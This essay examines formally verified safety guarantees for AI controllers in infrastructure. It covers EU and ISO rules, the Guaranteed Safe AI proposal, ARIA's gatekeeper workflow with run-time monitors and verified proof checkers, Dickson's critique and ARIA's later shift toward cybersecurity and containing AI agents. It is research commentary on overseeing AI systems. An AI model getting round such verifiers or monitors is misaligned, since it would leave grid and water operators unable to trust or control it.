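The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on functional safety and AI, TR 5469, in 2024. It describes possible approaches, such as placing conventional safety functions around an AI component, but a technical report cannot impose requirements. A planned technical specification, TS 22440, is meant to add them. In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues complained that standards offered only high-level principles and no concrete methods.

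The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its rules for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). AI inside products that already have their own EU safety laws has until 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards. The law presumes that a company following these standards complies. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for AI systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

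*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains which infrastructure systems would count as high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines. The system must be a safety component and help run one of the listed services, such as electricity or water supply, and its operator must be an officially designated critical entity. Systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030.

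The grid controller in the worked case may not qualify. The draft guidelines exclude systems that only optimise performance or cost. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system that forecasts electricity demand is not high-risk because separate equipment handles the core safety functions. But a system can also count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. A company could argue that the filter keeps a controller failure from endangering people, so a good filter might exempt the controller from the strictest rules. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

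None of these documents requires formal proof. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, recognizes it most clearly, as one of the recommended techniques for conventional safety software, with the strongest recommendation at the highest safety level. The AI Act, as published in 2024, does not mention formal proof. Its Article 9 requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so a company with a proof would still have to supply test results.

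## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal and the British programme that set out to test it

Current rules and standards let developers choose whether to use a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of the most dangerous systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, and that tests alone cannot supply one. Seventeen researchers wrote the paper, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

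The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, put £59 million into a programme to test the idea. According to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024), ARIA compared the intended guarantees with the safety standards of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, was the paper's lead author and hoped to test the idea on power grids, among other systems.

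### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. The world model is a plant model that may also cover people, weather or attackers. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier assesses how certain it is that the AI system meets the specification in the world model. Its result can be a proof that harm is impossible, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

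Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, checked against known ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
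| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few properties | Randomised tests |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic in which neural networks define some terms | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same search, using the system's internal states |
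| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want | The same, starting where failures are likeliest |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a figure for what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

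They consider a verifier at Level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee. But a high level does not make the model accurate. The proof for the water tank fits in a paragraph, which puts it at Level 10, and any engineer can audit the two-line plant model, which puts the model at Level 3 or higher. The tank still overflowed when the inflow was 0.12 m per minute instead of 0.10.

A Level 4 model would not necessarily have helped. The laws of hydraulics give the inflow for a known supply pressure, but they don't reveal that the water company has raised the pressure. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics leaves out the initial conditions, which people have to infer from observations.

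### A limit that holds for every condition

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, puts the goal as a formula. In slightly different notation, it is

P(unsafe trajectory | C) ≤ p, for every C in I.

A trajectory is the path the system takes over time. C is one possible set of conditions when the AI system goes into service, I is an infinite family of such conditions, and p is the highest acceptable probability of harm.

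For the tank, the set I might contain every inflow between 0.08 and 0.125 m per minute. Suppose a faulty controller lets the tank overflow whenever the inflow is above 0.124, and never otherwise. Those inflows make up about 2% of the range, so 100 tests at random inflows would all succeed about one time in ten. The average probability of overflow is also about 2%, which would meet a limit of 5%. The controller fails Dalrymple's formula, however, because the probability of overflow at an inflow of 0.1245 is 100%.

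The formula separates Bayesian uncertainty, which has probabilities attached to it, from Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which does not. Suppose the change in a grid's demand over the next minute is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 80 MW. A battery can absorb a surplus of up to 200 MW. Solar plants can also cut their output, but nobody is sure of their settings, so the cut could be anywhere from 0 to 100 MW. The chance of a surplus too large to handle is 0.009% if the plants cut the full 100 MW and 0.6% if they cut nothing. Because there is no basis for putting probabilities on the settings, the guarantee has to use the worst case, 0.6%.

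This is a probabilistic claim, but it is still a claim proved about a model. In the two-term bound, A now means that the real plant behaves like some member of the family I, and the proof makes P(U | A) at most p instead of zero:

P(U) ≤ P(not A) + p.

A smaller p therefore helps little if the family may well leave out how the real plant behaves.

Dalrymple's example of a specification counts only the harm the AI causes. It allows at most a one in 10,000 probability of harm to someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. If a collision-avoidance system prevented 950 near collisions and caused 30, only the 30 would count. This avoids the weakness of the risk ratio, in which prevented accidents can hide new ones. For a learned grid controller, though, someone must first define "doing nothing", since the grid always needs some form of control.

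To reach such a guarantee, Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper" workflow:

- AI systems help experts write the world model and the specification, and people review every change.
- A training program produces a controller that is easy to verify.
- Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the limit.
- A small program, which is itself formally verified, checks the proof. The controller goes into service only if the proof is correct.

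Nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof, because the checker rejects faulty proofs. Human reviewers still have to look for faults in the world model, because the checker cannot detect them.

### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that anyone will soon produce strong guarantees about the physical world. He writes that "at best we may obtain guarantees about rough approximations of such behavior," and only over short periods.

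His first example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make its software fail. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

He then turns to biology, because Dalrymple and colleagues propose verified screening of synthetic DNA. In 2022, researchers simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. He argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would mean simulating some 36 trillion cells for years. The simulation would also need a detailed description of the body to start from, and Google's map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the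 AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise calls such models far beyond the state of the art.

Dickson has three further objections:

- **Estimates are not guarantees.** Engineers can estimate how likely a bridge is to fail, but an estimate can be wrong. For a DNA synthesiser, even a reliable 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen would be far too high.
- **AI help will come too late.** AI is getting better at finding proofs, but the hardest work is in the modelling, where he saw little sign in 2024 that it would help enough.
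- **A proof may describe a different machine.** A buyer can check the proof but cannot easily check that the machine on the bench has the circuits and software the proof describes.

Dickson's objection about estimates only partly applies to Dalrymple and colleagues, who explicitly allow failure-rate limits above zero. He writes as though the advocates mostly promise a rate of zero, which is close to the position of Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro in an earlier paper that he also criticises. Limits above zero are also more useful for infrastructure than for pathogens. One failure in 1,000 demands was acceptable for the primary protection system at Sizewell B because a second system backed it up. Dickson is right, however, that p is not the failure rate of the real plant.

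### How well the replies hold up

**Conservative models.** Defenders answer that a model only has to give a range that contains the actual outcome. This answers much of the objection about initial conditions. The tank's controller only needs a signal showing that the level is below the threshold, and a float can provide that without any data on how the water is moving. For DNA, defenders suggest checking only whether a virus's proteins could get it into a human cell, and refusing to make any virus that could enter one. This would rule out some useful gene therapies, but it doesn't require simulating a whole body.

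The reply works less well for conditions that instruments don't show, such as the voltage at which a solar plant will disconnect. A range can also be too wide to be useful, as it would have been if it had covered the western grid's damping in 1996.

**Explicit uncertainty.** Dalrymple and colleagues say that the strength of a guarantee can reflect how reliable the model is. In a deliberately simple example, the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof covers n steps. The real system then meets the specification with a probability of at least

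(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A controller that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of staying safe all year is 90%. A filter that acts 50 times a second takes 4.32 million steps a day, so with the same ε the guaranteed probability of staying safe for a single day is about 1%.

The formula suits errors that arrive at random, such as faulty firmware updates, but it greatly overstates the risk from an error that was there from the start. If there is a 1% chance that the engineers' limit on the tank's inflow is wrong, it is wrong at every step or at none, so the chance of a whole year without an error is 99%, whereas the formula with ε at 1% gives practically zero. In both cases the guarantee depends on a probability that no proof provides. Someone has to estimate it from measurements, operating records or judgement, which is probabilistic assurance.

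Dalrymple and colleagues point out that any safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model has the advantage of making those beliefs explicit. They also argue that if no model is good enough to ensure safety, then presumably nothing can. That goes too far if "ensure" includes showing that failure is improbable. Years of failure-free operation of the real plant can justify some confidence without any equations for the plant, although they cannot justify claiming a very low failure rate.

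Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible, because the scenarios that worry them most involve an AI that predicts the world well enough to carry out complicated plans reliably. The argument has some force for deliberate attacks, but it does not cover accidents. A controller can black out a grid without being able to predict how the grid will behave, and a poor model makes this more likely.

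Dalrymple limited the first applications to problems that are "known in principle" and "predictable in principle". Scientists should already understand the system, and neither measurement nor sensitivity to small differences in the starting state should be the main difficulty. This excludes most of Dickson's examples, such as predicting whether a chatbot's answer will mislead voters.

Grid balancing was on Dalrymple's list of possible applications, and the physics of generators and power lines is well established. But measurement is a bigger problem than the criteria suggest, because owners of solar, wind and battery plants often cannot say reliably what settings their plants use. Dalrymple seems to have been aware of this, because he also listed keeping network models up to date, for example by adding new rooftop solar panels.

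Engineers can design a system so that its properties are easier to prove, as chip designers do when they follow rules that keep circuits predictable. Dalrymple and colleagues describe combining simple verified parts, including sensors and processors that reveal tampering, into larger verified systems. A new battery plant built this way could report its settings in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed, which would remove one common source of model error. This approach would not help with equipment already on the grid, most of which will stay there for decades.

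Even new hardware can behave differently from its model. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the chips. In some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change the data in the next row, which would be impossible in a purely digital model.

**Run-time checks.** Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over. The monitor is needed because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, although some critics argue that a real guarantee would make a monitor unnecessary. The more serious problems are that some errors become visible only when it is too late to act and that the backup also needs an accurate model.

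They also suggest guarantees that expire, after which the system must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. This gives small errors less time to accumulate. In the one-generator grid with an inertia constant of 4 s, an unnoticed deficit of 0.01 per unit lowers the frequency by 0.125 Hz in 2 seconds and 0.625 Hz in 10 seconds if nothing responds. A margin can cover the first drop, but the second exceeds the 0.5 Hz limit.

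The verifier then has to keep up with the plant. Albustami and colleagues' certificate for the 39-bus grid covered 2.5 seconds but took about 8 minutes to compute. Dalrymple mentions a less demanding method, similar to Wabersich and colleagues' backup plans. Before each action, the verifier checks only that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. This works only where such a controller exists.

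### What the two sides agree on

The dispute is narrower than it looks, because both sides accept that a proof is about a model and that formal proof works for software. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, from May 2026, describes guarantees for physical systems as "relative to a formal model". Dickson wants more software to be formally verified because AI may soon run power plants and water treatment works. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, though he doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

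They even agree that a proof must be shown to apply to the actual machine. Ammann writes that people who receive a proof need good reason to believe it concerns the system in front of them, and treats this as an open problem.

The two sides still disagree about how often a model can be cautious enough to be true and still precise enough to be useful, and about how much AI can help to build one. Neither side can settle this by argument, because the answer probably differs between a tank, a power grid and a human body. AI has improved faster since 2024 than the programme's directors expected, which weakens Dickson's objection where it concerns finding proofs and writing software. But even a better AI will not have a plant's settings unless someone records them.

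### The first applications

The original programme had three parts: a common language for models and proofs, AI systems trained to use it, and applications. For the second part, Dalrymple wanted to show in simulation that a learned controller with a proven limit on its failure probability could outperform controllers without one. For the third, he wanted an organisation to use a guaranteed system in its real operations. Together, these would have directly tested whether such guarantees are worth having.

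The grid project was SAGEflex, at the University of Oxford. According to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, it concerns the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries due to join the British grid over the next decade. Together, these devices could adjust their power use by as much as several large power stations can change their output, but one central computer could not direct them all. The researchers therefore use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn to coordinate. PSAL Oxford says the lack of safety guarantees prevents grid operators and companies from adopting this method. The project was to create test problems and a software platform, extend the platform to the gatekeeper workflow, and work out what a gatekeeper for this use would need.

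PSAL Oxford's page lists two results from 2026. One is GradMAP, a training method for coordinating large numbers of devices while accounting for network limits and uncertainty. The other demonstrates that AI data centres could help stabilise the grid's frequency by using a learned controller to adjust how much power their processors may draw. Both are advances in control, but PSAL Oxford does not describe either as having a proof or a proven limit on failures.

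A guarantee for such a system would depend on whether the devices fail independently. Suppose 100,000 car chargers, each drawing 7 kW, are set to switch off when the grid needs it, reducing demand by 700 MW. If each has an independent 2% chance of not responding, the shortfall will be very close to 14 MW, and a model can predict it without data on individual chargers. But if one manufacturer supplied a fifth of the chargers and sends out an update that stops them responding, those chargers alone will cause a shortfall of 140 MW. A world model that treats failures as independent would give the second case a probability of almost zero.

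Another project, SAILS, studies the supply of medicines. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses. The team is now working with companies on systems to reduce costs and deliver more drugs on time. ARIA reports no guaranteed controller in service from this project either.

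### The change of course

In November 2025, ARIA stopped the selection of a team for the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple said in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought general models would soon have many of the abilities the team was meant to develop. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected nobody. The £18 million set aside for this work went to the tools for modelling and proof.

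ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, although existing projects could finish. These applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than a general chat service. ARIA says the approach relied on the hypothesis that the riskiest models might not become openly available, which it now considers false. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient to powerful AI, starting with cybersecurity.

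Dalrymple also expected quicker results from software and saw a direct use for it in critical infrastructure. Power grids and water systems once had dedicated wires for their control signals but now send many of them over the internet, so he suggested protecting the connections with a formally verified firewall. An earlier American military programme had shown that verified software could withstand determined attacks, even on a helicopter with people on board. Formal verification used to take too much labour for large systems, but ARIA hopes AI will reduce the work required.

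The change is not evidence against the method, because the stated reasons for it do not include a guarantee failing on a physical system or the models proving too inaccurate. However, it postpones the test that would have provided evidence. A verified firewall can keep an attacker from sending commands to a power station, but it does not ensure that a learned controller inside the firewall issues safe commands.

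Since the second thesis, ARIA has announced £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects. The projects will test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in everyday use. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

Control of physical systems remains a later aim. Ammann lists energy, transport and industrial processes among the areas to move into as the tools improve, and describes a design in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup are certified together. A direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible, so the programme is also working on neural certificates. An AI system learns a function that plays the same role as a control barrier function. A simpler program then checks that the function meets the required conditions everywhere in the model, which is much easier than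 finding the function.

As AI makes proofs easier to produce, Ammann expects that human scrutiny will need to shift to the specifications and the assumptions around them. The second thesis therefore includes tools that help people find hidden assumptions and compare the model with incoming measurements. The programme ends in late 2027, and ARIA has not yet decided whether to invite further applications before then.
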